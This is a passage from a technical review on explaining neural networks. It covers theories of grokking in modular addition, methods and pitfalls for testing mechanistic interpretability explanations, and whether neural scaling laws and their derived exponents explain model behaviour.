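This is a precise derivation in Hempel's sense, but it covers only the end of training. The theorem assumes that the network trains on all possible sums, so there are no new sums and no delay to explain. Nanda's transformer used 5 frequencies where the theorem would require 56, though that transformer falls outside the theorem's assumptions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) argues that earlier work had not explained why gradient-based training should find these waves, and tries to derive the choice of frequencies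 from statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks throughout training and describes weight decay as pruning the frequencies that the final network does not use.

A general theory can also wrongly predict how a network arranges its possible answers. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), an established theory of how classifiers arrange their classes late in training predicts that a network with P possible answers will spread them over P − 1 dimensions. Networks that learn modular addition instead arrange them in circles, each of which needs only two dimensions.

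### Why generalising comes late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay in generalisation as a late shift from lazy training to feature learning. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, and generalises only once it has learned better ones.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on a task where theory predicts how much data each regime needs. To learn a quadratic function of D inputs, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs only on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. They predicted that grokking could occur between these two amounts, and it did. They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α, since a large α keeps a network lazy for longer.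 On the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, changing α alone lengthened the delay or eliminated it.

Kumar and colleagues also found grokking in a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and its weights grew during training. An explanation that relies on shrinking weights cannot cover this case, though it can still be right about networks whose weights do shrink. They suggest that weight decay may speed up the move out of the lazy regime.

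*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) linked grokking to large initial weights and induced it on images, text and molecules. Kumar and colleagues attribute this link to large weights making a network lazy. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) confirms that increasing the initial weights moves a network smoothly from ordinary learning to grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes grokking mathematically as fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to a better one.

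Kumar and colleagues do not derive how long the delay will last or exactly how much data a network needs. Their account also does not cover models that have no features to learn. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in one such model, linear regression, and suggest that it may occur in any model whose training is guided by both error and complexity.

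### The simpler solution wins

Singular learning theory measures a solution's complexity by its learning coefficient. Memorising and generalising both fit the training data, so the theory favours whichever solution has the lower coefficient. Storing thousands of separate sums presumably requires setting the weights more precisely than storing one rule does, so the generalising solution should have the lower coefficient. This would explain why the network ends up generalising, but not why it does so late. The delay would have to come from the time gradient descent takes to move from the memorising solution to the generalising one.

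*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* treats it as an open question how far the theory can predict when a model will grok. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how to estimate the theory's coefficient, a measure of complexity, in a network that groks addition modulo 53. Other measures of complexity fall during grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* cites work from 2024 in which the shortest description of the network became shorter. *Less is More* (2025) measured the number of directions in which activations vary locally. This number dropped in the runs that generalised, while in the two that did not, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. The paper measured it on the training examples alone, so it could signal generalisation without test data. A falling coefficient would fit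 singular learning theory too, but it would also fit every other account in which a network discards memorised answers, since they all imply some kind of simplification.

### Circuit efficiency and its predictions

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a more concrete version of the same idea. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights, so together these two pressures favour the more efficient circuit by the end of training. Grokking then requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

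Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every additional example. A generalising circuit already handles the additional examples, so its efficiency stays the same. They therefore predicted a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient, and below which the network should memorise.

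They first checked the premise by training some networks to only memorise, using random labels, and others to only generalise, using a lot of data. They confirmed that over 95% of the strength of the generalising networks' scores came from the wave-like components. As the training set grew, only the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores.

They then tested for an effect that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. Their theory implied that a network that has learned to add perfectly should go back to memorising if it continues training on a subset of its data smaller than the critical size, even though the subset contains nothing new. They called this "ungrokking". As the subset shrank, accuracy on the other sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of sizes. The theory also implied that the strength of weight decay should not move this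 threshold, because it affects how fast the better circuit takes over, not which circuit is better. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided. Similar results on other tasks make it unlikely that the effect is limited to addition.

The theory does not predict whether a network near the critical size will settle on one circuit or end up with a mixture, which would generalise only partly ("semi-grokking"). Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 sums, and at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. They expect that many of these would have generalised fully with more training. These results are much weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, which follows from the theory but not from the lazy-to-rich account.

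Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient circuits in a similar way, which would explain why some networks grok without weight decay. They don't explain why generalising circuits form slowly. They expect language models to have many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they form, so the sharp jump depends on a task with only two kinds of solution. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study that found grokking during the training of large language models, but at different times for different kinds of text.

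### Laws for the length of the delay

None of these accounts gives the date of the jump, so other researchers have measured it and fitted formulas. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs that grokked and found that

T ∝ H^−0.27 D^−2.04 η^−0.50 λ^−0.64,

where T is the time to generalise, H the model's size, D the share of the data used for training, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the size cuts it by only about a sixth.

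The formula probably fails near the smallest amount of data that allows grokking. Its exponent implies that cutting the training set from 26% to 25% of the data should lengthen training by about 8%. Power and colleagues found an increase of 40 to 50% for each 1% of data removed in that range, on a task about permutations of five objects. The difference in tasks may explain part of the gap. But the formula was fitted only to runs that grokked, so it cannot locate the threshold below which networks fail to grok.

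For weight decay, a simple argument gives the exponent. If weight decay alone shrinks the weights, their sum of squares V falls by a factor of about 1 − 2ηλ per step, so shrinking from V₁ (when the network has memorised) to V₂ (when it generalises) takes

ln(V₁/V₂) / (2ηλ) steps.

The delay should therefore be inversely proportional to λ. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this with ten runs at each value of λ. At λ = 0.1, V fell from 13,419 to 1,942. The formula gives a delay of about 9,700 steps for that fall, and the measured delay was about 12,100. At λ = 1, the formula gives 1,150 steps and the measured delay was about 990. The formula is roughly right, but only in a limited range. No run generalised at λ = 0.01 or below, only three of ten did at λ = 2, and none did at λ = 5.

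*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) found that V shrank exponentially in its experiments, but at about a quarter of the rate this argument implies. Its median R² of 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit) comes from 39 runs selected for having an R² above 0.9. The formula also needs V₂, which is known only after the network has generalised. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) offers a partial remedy for this. When only the learning rate varied, networks generalised at nearly the same overall weight size, about 49 at λ = 3, even though the time they took varied sevenfold. But that size changes with weight decay and with the modulus, and the weights in Kumar's counterexample never shrink.

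Predicting which networks will grok is harder. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) proposes that grokking starts at the model size at which memorising and generalising take equally long. When the researchers varied weight decay, knowing this size did not improve predictions based on the modulus and weight decay alone.

| Account | What it explains | What it predicted before the experiment | What it leaves out |
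|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit in the network | How the finished network adds, and how gradual change produces a sudden jump | Which frequencies the network can and cannot do without | When the jump comes, and why training finds this algorithm |
| Margin maximisation | Why each neuron uses a single frequency | The largest possible margin, and the use of every frequency | The delay, and why transformers use only a few frequencies |
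| Lazy to feature learning | Why fitting comes before generalising, even without weight decay | Grokking at intermediate amounts of data, and a delay that depends on output scale | The length of the delay, the algorithm learned, and grokking in linear regression |
| Singular learning theory | Why the simpler solution wins in the end | A lower learning coefficient for the generalising solution | The delay, and the effect of the learning rate |
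| Circuit efficiency | Why the amount of data decides between memorising and generalising | Ungrokking, at a threshold that does not depend on the strength of weight decay | Grokking without weight decay, and why the generalising circuit forms slowly |
| Fitted and derived delay laws | How the delay varies with data, learning rate and weight decay | A delay inversely proportional to weight decay, which held roughly and within limits | The algorithm learned, and whether a given network will grok at all |

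## Whether a mechanistic explanation can be shown to be the right one

An explanation can do well in a test and still be wrong. For example, the clock formula fitted a network's scores fairly well even though the network was using the pizza algorithm. Some researchers expect stricter tests to single out the right mechanism, but others have shown that several incompatible mechanisms can get perfect results on current tests.

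### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. To apply it to a network, a researcher proposes an algorithm and decides which activations hold each of its intermediate values. The researcher then checks whether changing those activations affects the network in the same way as changing the values affects the algorithm.

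*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the check with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores it in a group of activations L, and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it computes S = 9. If the researcher replaces S in the first run with 9, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same change in the network by copying the activations L from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If L holds x + y, the network should also output 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the result predicted in advance.

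A single swap is weak evidence that L holds x + y. With these numbers, the network would also output 12 if L held y + z or x + z, because each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses 1, 3 and 5 as the first input instead, and the output is then 14 if L holds x + y, 12 if it holds y + z and 13 if it holds x + z. For numbers from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs to swap between. If the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, and on the matching swaps for the activations that hold z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the two agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses such scores to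 treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The swaps are a stronger test than checking answers, since a network can add three numbers perfectly without computing x + y. They are also a stronger test than a probe, a small model trained to read a property off the activations, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applies the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network built on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test right, and its activations partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other got 46% right and showed no such match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to three-number addition with GPT-2 small. It compares five hypotheses at each layer: the model has added nothing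 yet, has added one of the three possible pairs, or has added all three numbers.

### Swapping everything that should not matter

An explanation also implies that many changes inside the network should make no difference. Redwood Research's 2022 method *Causal Scrubbing* makes as many of these changes as possible at once.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C does nothing relevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher should then be able to replace A's activation with its activation for (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The hypothesis does not allow the same replacement for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C can take its activation from any input. To test the hypothesis, the researcher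 works backwards from the output, at each step replacing an activation with one picked at random from all those the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Redwood tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Redwood's scale gives the intact model 100% and a model tested against randomly shuffled labels 0%. The hypothesis was that three attention heads deliver the answer. It scored 88% with an added explanation of how two of the heads work, and 84% with an explanation of only the third. With both explanations the score fell to 72%, so the more detailed version contained errors that did not show up in the scores of the vaguer ones.

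The method also showed that the usual explanation of induction heads was incomplete. According to that explanation, an earlier head adds information to each token about the one before it, and the induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. This explanation recovered only 35% of a small model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. Redwood raised the figure to 86% by revising the explanation so that the head could compare three consecutive tokens and receive information through several more routes.

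A high score is informative only if the hypothesis is specific. A hypothesis that every activation matters allows no replacements, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. The method cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the test data. It can also give too high a score to a hypothesis that leaves out parts of the network that work against the right answer. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, and that these led the group to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any network larger than a toy.

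### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The function XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations and count how many passed the standard tests.

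They first tested every circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. There were 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all. Then they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 different placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

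The same neuron can be interpreted as different logic gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.4 when one of them is, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts any activation above 0.2 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.7.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

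These counts overstate the problem for real models in one respect. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few cases to fit. When the researchers trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding gates beyond four made no noticeable difference. A language model's behaviour covers far more cases and should rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they argue that those who believe this should have to show it.

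Ayonrinde and Jaburi list simplicity as an explanatory virtue, but Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. Testing the explanations on new inputs does not help either, because they have already been tested on every possible XOR input.

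A better reply is that several descriptions can be true together. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which refer to different quantities but predict the same results. The neuron in the example above counts how many inputs are 1, and "OR" and "AND" are both rough descriptions of that count. Two circuits that can each compute XOR alone may also both be at work in the intact network, just as GPT-2 small has backup name-mover heads. This reply fails if a researcher claims that one circuit is the mechanism and that everything outside it is irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues suggest addressing this problem by requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Two rival explanations would then have to predict what happens when a researcher changes neurons that only one of them uses, and an experiment could often decide between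 them.

### When the mapping does the work

A large network rarely stores an intermediate value in a neat group of neurons. Researchers therefore apply a function φ to a layer's activations, swap part of the result between two runs, and use the inverse of φ to turn the modified result back into activations. They train φ to make the network agree with the proposed algorithm as often as possible. φ is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

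*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without any limit on φ, the map used to match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem's assumptions include that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces it. A sufficiently complicated φ can then recover the input from the activations, compute the value the algorithm would have at that point and, when that value is swapped for another, find activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The network and the algorithm then agree perfectly, but because φ computes the algorithm's values, the network need not compute them itself.

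The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so the evidence for networks that cannot comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the Pythia language models, which have between 31 and 410 million weights, and the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm's one intermediate value records which of two orders the names come in. When φ was a multilayer neural network, swaps matched this algorithm 100% of the time in untrained models with random weights. The 410-million-weight model began to master the task only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect agreement at every step before that as well.

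In a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same type, where the items in a pair are either equal or unequal. With a linear φ, agreement with the proposed algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which a researcher would take as a sign of where the computation happens. With a non-linear φ the drop disappeared. Even with random weights, agreement in the first layer exceeded 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% whichever φ was used. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a φ that was too small, so the experiments support the "any algorithm" claim less fully than the theorem does.

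Restricting φ to linear functions is an effective way to address this result. On the indirect-object task, agreement under a linear φ rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. But the restriction assumes that networks encode concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and for those a linear φ could lead a researcher to reject the right algorithm. They also found that agreement under a linear φ was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so φ itself may have learned some of the task. They say they cannot formally justify preferring linear functions. The restriction does not address Méloux's result, which did not depend on elaborate mappings.

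Testing on new cases also works here, if they differ enough from the training cases. The learned functions did well on new sentences containing familiar names, but when Sutter and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. A network that tracks the order of names should do so for any names, so this failure suggests that φ had memorised how to produce particular names. The claim that several descriptions can be true does not defend the explanation here, because a network with random weights does not identify indirect objects by any algorithm.

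### Scores that depend on how a circuit is cut out

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit depended on replacing the other heads' activations with averages. They could instead have set those activations to zero, copied them from a single random sentence (resampling), or cut individual connections and left the heads in place.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares such choices for the same circuit. Resampling gave systematically lower scores than averaging, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers removed whole heads. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average. Some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Such scores would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

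A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. If leaving them out raised the circuit's average logit difference to 4, against the full model's 3.56, the circuit would score 112% despite omitting part of the model's mechanism. Averages can also hide errors. If a model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, and a circuit has 1 on half of them and 5 on the rest, both average 3. The circuit looks perfectly faithful even though its logit difference is wrong on every prompt. Comparing the two prompt by prompt would reveal these errors.

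Redwood Research argues that resampling is the right choice for testing the claim that a head carries no information relevant to the task. Replacing the head's activation with its activation on a random other input keeps everything about it normal except that information, whereas zeros and averages can put the network in a state that never occurs in use. This is a good argument, but a researcher still has to choose which inputs to sample from. Averages over sentences of one type preserve whatever those sentences share, so the circuit does not have to compute it, while averages over all kinds of text do not give the circuit that help. The idea that several descriptions can be true has some force here, because the two resulting scores measure different things, and both can be right as long as researchers say which one they are reporting. Limits on φ are irrelevant because this kind of score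 does not use φ.

### Features in networks with random weights

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder's features automatically, by how well a language model's description of each feature predicts when that feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports in its title that such scores fail to separate trained networks from untrained ones.

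One likely reason is that text has its own structure. Even a transformer with random weights represents "John" and "store" with different numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "John" and a describer can name it correctly. That description is true of the text but doesn't explain what the network does with it.

Testing the descriptions on more text would not expose the problem, because they are accurate. Requiring linear directions would not help either, because the autoencoder's directions are already linear. Intervening on the features does distinguish the two kinds of network. For example, Anthropic's swap of Texas features for California ones has no counterpart in a network that cannot name capitals. The result therefore undermines automated description scores as evidence that a network uses a feature, but it does not weaken the evidence from interventions.

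### What would settle it

Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the strongest measures researchers can devise "give a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Researchers therefore use weaker ones, and Gao proposes that the field measure its progress by moving to increasingly strict tests. The sparse circuits already passed a slightly stricter test than Wang's circuit did, in which Gao's team replaced the deleted parts with averages over all the training text. A commenter on the essay doubts that this approach leads to full understanding, because an explanation is only safe if no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and nobody can hold that much detail in mind.

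In the talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger says that the field needs benchmarks to know what success looks like. The most useful benchmark would contain networks whose mechanism is known because somebody wrote the weights by hand, as ARC did for its smallest network. It would also contain networks with random weights, which have no mechanism to find. A good method would recover the planted algorithm, reject other algorithms that give the same outputs, and find nothing in the random networks. Automated feature descriptions and interchange intervention accuracy with an unrestricted φ both fail on the random networks. Stanford AI Lab describes a way of training networks to follow a chosen algorithm, which would supply many more examples. But that training rewards networks for responding correctly to interchange interventions, so these networks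 could not provide an independent check on those interventions.

Success on hand-written networks would not guarantee success on trained ones, which may work in ways that nobody would think of writing down. For trained networks, the best available check is to use each rival explanation to predict the results of experiments that were not used to find it, on new kinds of input. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a check for unexpected behaviour in language models, in which AI agents have to predict how the model will respond after an edit to the prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

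An experiment can rule out at least one of two rival mechanisms if they predict different results. If they predict the same result for every intervention anyone can devise, including changes to parts of the network that only one of them uses, the dispute between them is no longer about how the network behaves.

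## Whether a law that predicts also explains: the case of scaling exponents

Scaling laws predict well, but it is unclear whether they explain anything. Hoffmann's formula, for example, predicts a language model's loss from its size with an exponent of about 0.34, but nobody has established why the exponent is 0.34 rather than 0.1 or 1.

### Kepler's rule and Newton's derivation

Hempel held that explaining a fact means deriving it from a law, which favours counting the scaling law as an explanation. Hoffmann's formula implies that Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher, given each model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Woodward's test also favours the law, because the formula gives the loss Gopher would have had with more text. Older sciences long relied on such rules. Simon and colleagues list the laws of Snell, Boyle, Ohm and others as regularities that people found by measurement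 and understood only later.

On the opposing view, the fitted curve is itself what needs explaining, as Kepler's laws did. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year grows as the cube of its distance from the sun, so anyone who knew the distance could predict the year. Newton derived the rule. For a circular orbit, the sun's pull GMm/r² must equal the force that keeps the planet turning, 4π²mr/T², which gives

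T² = 4π²r³/GM.

In Kepler's rule, T² grows as r³, where T is a planet's orbital period and r is its distance from the sun. The cube follows from the inverse-square law of gravity. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, T² would grow as r⁴. The derivation also covers other systems, such as Jupiter's moons, which follow the same exponent with Jupiter's mass in place of the sun's. Kepler's rule alone gives no reason to expect either result.

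Scaling laws have a weaker claim to explain than Kepler's laws because their exponents vary. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that an exponent can depend on whether the network learns features and on how researchers prepare the data. A law that varies with such details is closer to a summary of one set of experiments, which is the kind of generalisation Hempel wanted to exclude. So a fitted law can explain why one model has a lower loss than another in the same family, but not why the exponent has its value or what would change it.

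### Which number a theory has to match

The measured exponent depends on whether researchers subtract the irreducible loss, the part no model can remove, before fitting. Suppose a model's loss is 3, of which 2 is irreducible and the remaining 1 falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.34. A model ten times as large has a loss of 2 + 0.46 = 2.46. Fitting a power law to the total loss then gives an exponent of 0.09.

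Kaplan's team reported a scaling exponent of about 0.076 for language models, using a formula without a term for irreducible loss. Hoffmann's formula includes that term and gives an exponent of 0.34. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted the losses of six Pythia models, adding the term nearly doubled the exponent. Researchers therefore first tested some theories against the wrong exponent.

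### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a network maps its inputs onto a smooth surface with d dimensions. It uses extra weights to cut this surface into smaller patches and makes a separate straight-line prediction on each. If the patches have sides of length s, covering the surface takes about N = s^−d of them. A straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, and

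L ∝ N^(−4/d).

Halving the sides cuts the loss to a sixteenth, which takes 16 times as many weights when d is 4 and about a million times as many when d is 20. This would explain why loss can keep falling smoothly over a wide range of model sizes, and why different architectures trained on the same data have similar exponents.

The formula worked well where Sharma and Kaplan controlled the dimension. They trained small networks to imitate random ones with between 2 and 19 inputs, and the dimension they measured in the activations nearly equalled 4 divided by the exponent. For GPT-type language models that quotient was about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. They say that 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, because real data may have structure that makes it easier to learn. With a dimension of at least 90, that limit is 0.044 or less, which is little help in forecasting.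 An exponent of 0.34 fits the measurement even less well, since it would require only about 12 dimensions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* adds that text is a sequence of separate tokens and has no obvious smooth surface.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data and separated it from a second effect. Once a network is very wide compared with its data set, the gap between its loss and the infinite-width value shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the data. The dimension of the data affects the exponent only outside that regime. On standard image collections, the link between exponent and dimension was less clear than in the imitation experiments, but switching to other images or adding noise changed the exponent a lot, while merging the classes into broader ones did not. This is good evidence that the inputs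 affect the exponent, even if 4/d is the wrong formula.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Suppose the share of predictions that need skill k is proportional to k^−(a+1). A network with the first n skills still does badly on predictions that need the others, so its removable loss is proportional to

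Σ k^−(a+1) over k > n ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(a+1) dk = n^−a/a.

If a is 0.34, doubling n leaves 2^−0.34, or 79%, of the removable loss. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, doubling the weights doubles n, so a is also the scaling exponent for model size.

The same assumptions give an exponent for data if a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn from D examples is the one for which D × n^−(a+1) reaches that number, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the removable loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). For an a of 0.34, the data exponent should be 0.25. Hoffmann's original fit had 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, which is close. The later fit of the same measurements in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* had 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, but the theory predicts a smaller exponent for data than for size. Michaud and colleagues looked at exponents from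 many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

The theory explains why loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 small problems whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each problem abruptly, but their average loss across all the problems fell smoothly. But even on this task, which was designed to fit the theory, loss fell with training steps with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because networks learned the rarer problems sooner than expected.

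"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for skills in a real language model by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those that would change its weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense as skills. If the theory is right, plotting group size against rank on logarithmic scales should give a slope of −(a+1), where a is the scaling exponent. The expected slope was −1.08, based on an exponent of 0.083 fitted without an irreducible loss. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That result fits any a between about 0.04 and 0.44, a range that includes both 0.083 and 0.34. The groups are evidence that something like skills exists, but their sizes barely test the exponent.

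On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions draw on several skills, though they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory so that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel instead of strictly one by one.

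### Overlapping directions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derive the loss from the overlaps that superposition creates when a model of width m represents far more than m tokens and concepts. Geometry limits how small these overlaps can be. For ν directions, the average squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)).

Five arrows on a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, reach this limit exactly. Their overlaps are 0.31 and 0.81 in size, and the average of the squares is 0.375, which matches the formula. For 50,000 tokens in a model of width 1,000, the limit is about 1/1,000, and doubling the width roughly halves it. Because the loss from interference is roughly proportional to the squared overlap, it should fall as 1/m. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as they are not too skewed. If a network instead leaves out rare features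 to keep the common ones separate, its loss depends on the frequencies, much as in Michaud's theory.

This argument concerns the width of the residual stream, so it does not depend on the disputed claim that single neurons have single meanings. GPT-2 small has to represent 50,257 possible tokens in 768 dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. In four families of openly available models, loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

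Engineers usually make a model deeper as well as wider, so a theory of width alone cannot give the exponent for the total number of weights. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, 2026) found that the loss due to limited depth falls roughly as one over the number of layers. They attribute this to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. A fit to Hoffmann's measurements gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth.

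Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these ideas to predict the scaling exponents. The number of weights, N, is about 12m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. In the best-shaped model, width and depth grow in proportion, so both grow as N^(1/3) and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). They also argue that loss falls as training time to the power −1/3, because of how the step that turns scores into probabilities behaves when one answer is much likelier than the rest. Each training step normally uses new text, so the data exponent should be about a third as well. On this view, the type of text changes the coefficients in the formula but not the exponents.

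The theory's exponent of one third is close to the 0.28 to 0.37 found by fitting size and data jointly to Hoffmann's models. It is further from the average data exponent of 0.41 found by fitting each model size separately. No other theory matches large language models as well. But Hoffmann's measurements had been public for years before anyone derived these exponents, so the match shows that the theory is consistent with the measurements, not that it could have predicted them.

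### Exponents from the statistics of text

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* challenges several of these theories. The researchers linked about 8,000 points at random, generated sequences by moving randomly along the links, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the data does, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. A power law fitted the model-size results about 7 times better than an exponential curve, and the data results about 24 times better. A power-law loss therefore doesn't require power-law frequencies in the data, although such frequencies may still be the cause in language.

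They then trained the same kind of transformer on increasingly realistic text. The size exponent was 0.98 for text generated from a table of word pairs, 0.55 for text written by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text written by a two-layer one. The data exponent stayed near 0.5. The change in the size exponent is hard to reconcile with the claim that data affects only the coefficients. Liu and Gore could reply that their argument requires confident predictions, and the next token in the simplest text is very uncertain. On real text, the size exponent was about 0.35 under the usual way of setting weights and learning rates and about 0.5 under µP. Other settings differed too, so the comparison is preliminary, but it suggests that the data alone may not determine the exponent.

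Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to calculating an exponent from measurements of text. Their theory uses two such measurements, γ and β. Uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the number of preceding tokens, n, grows, and its distance from that floor shrinks as n^−γ. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β.

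A training set of P tokens contains random coincidences that produce apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can only learn from a correlation that stands out from this noise, so the greatest distance it can use is where n^−β equals P^(−1/2), or n = P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into n^−γ gives the removable loss:

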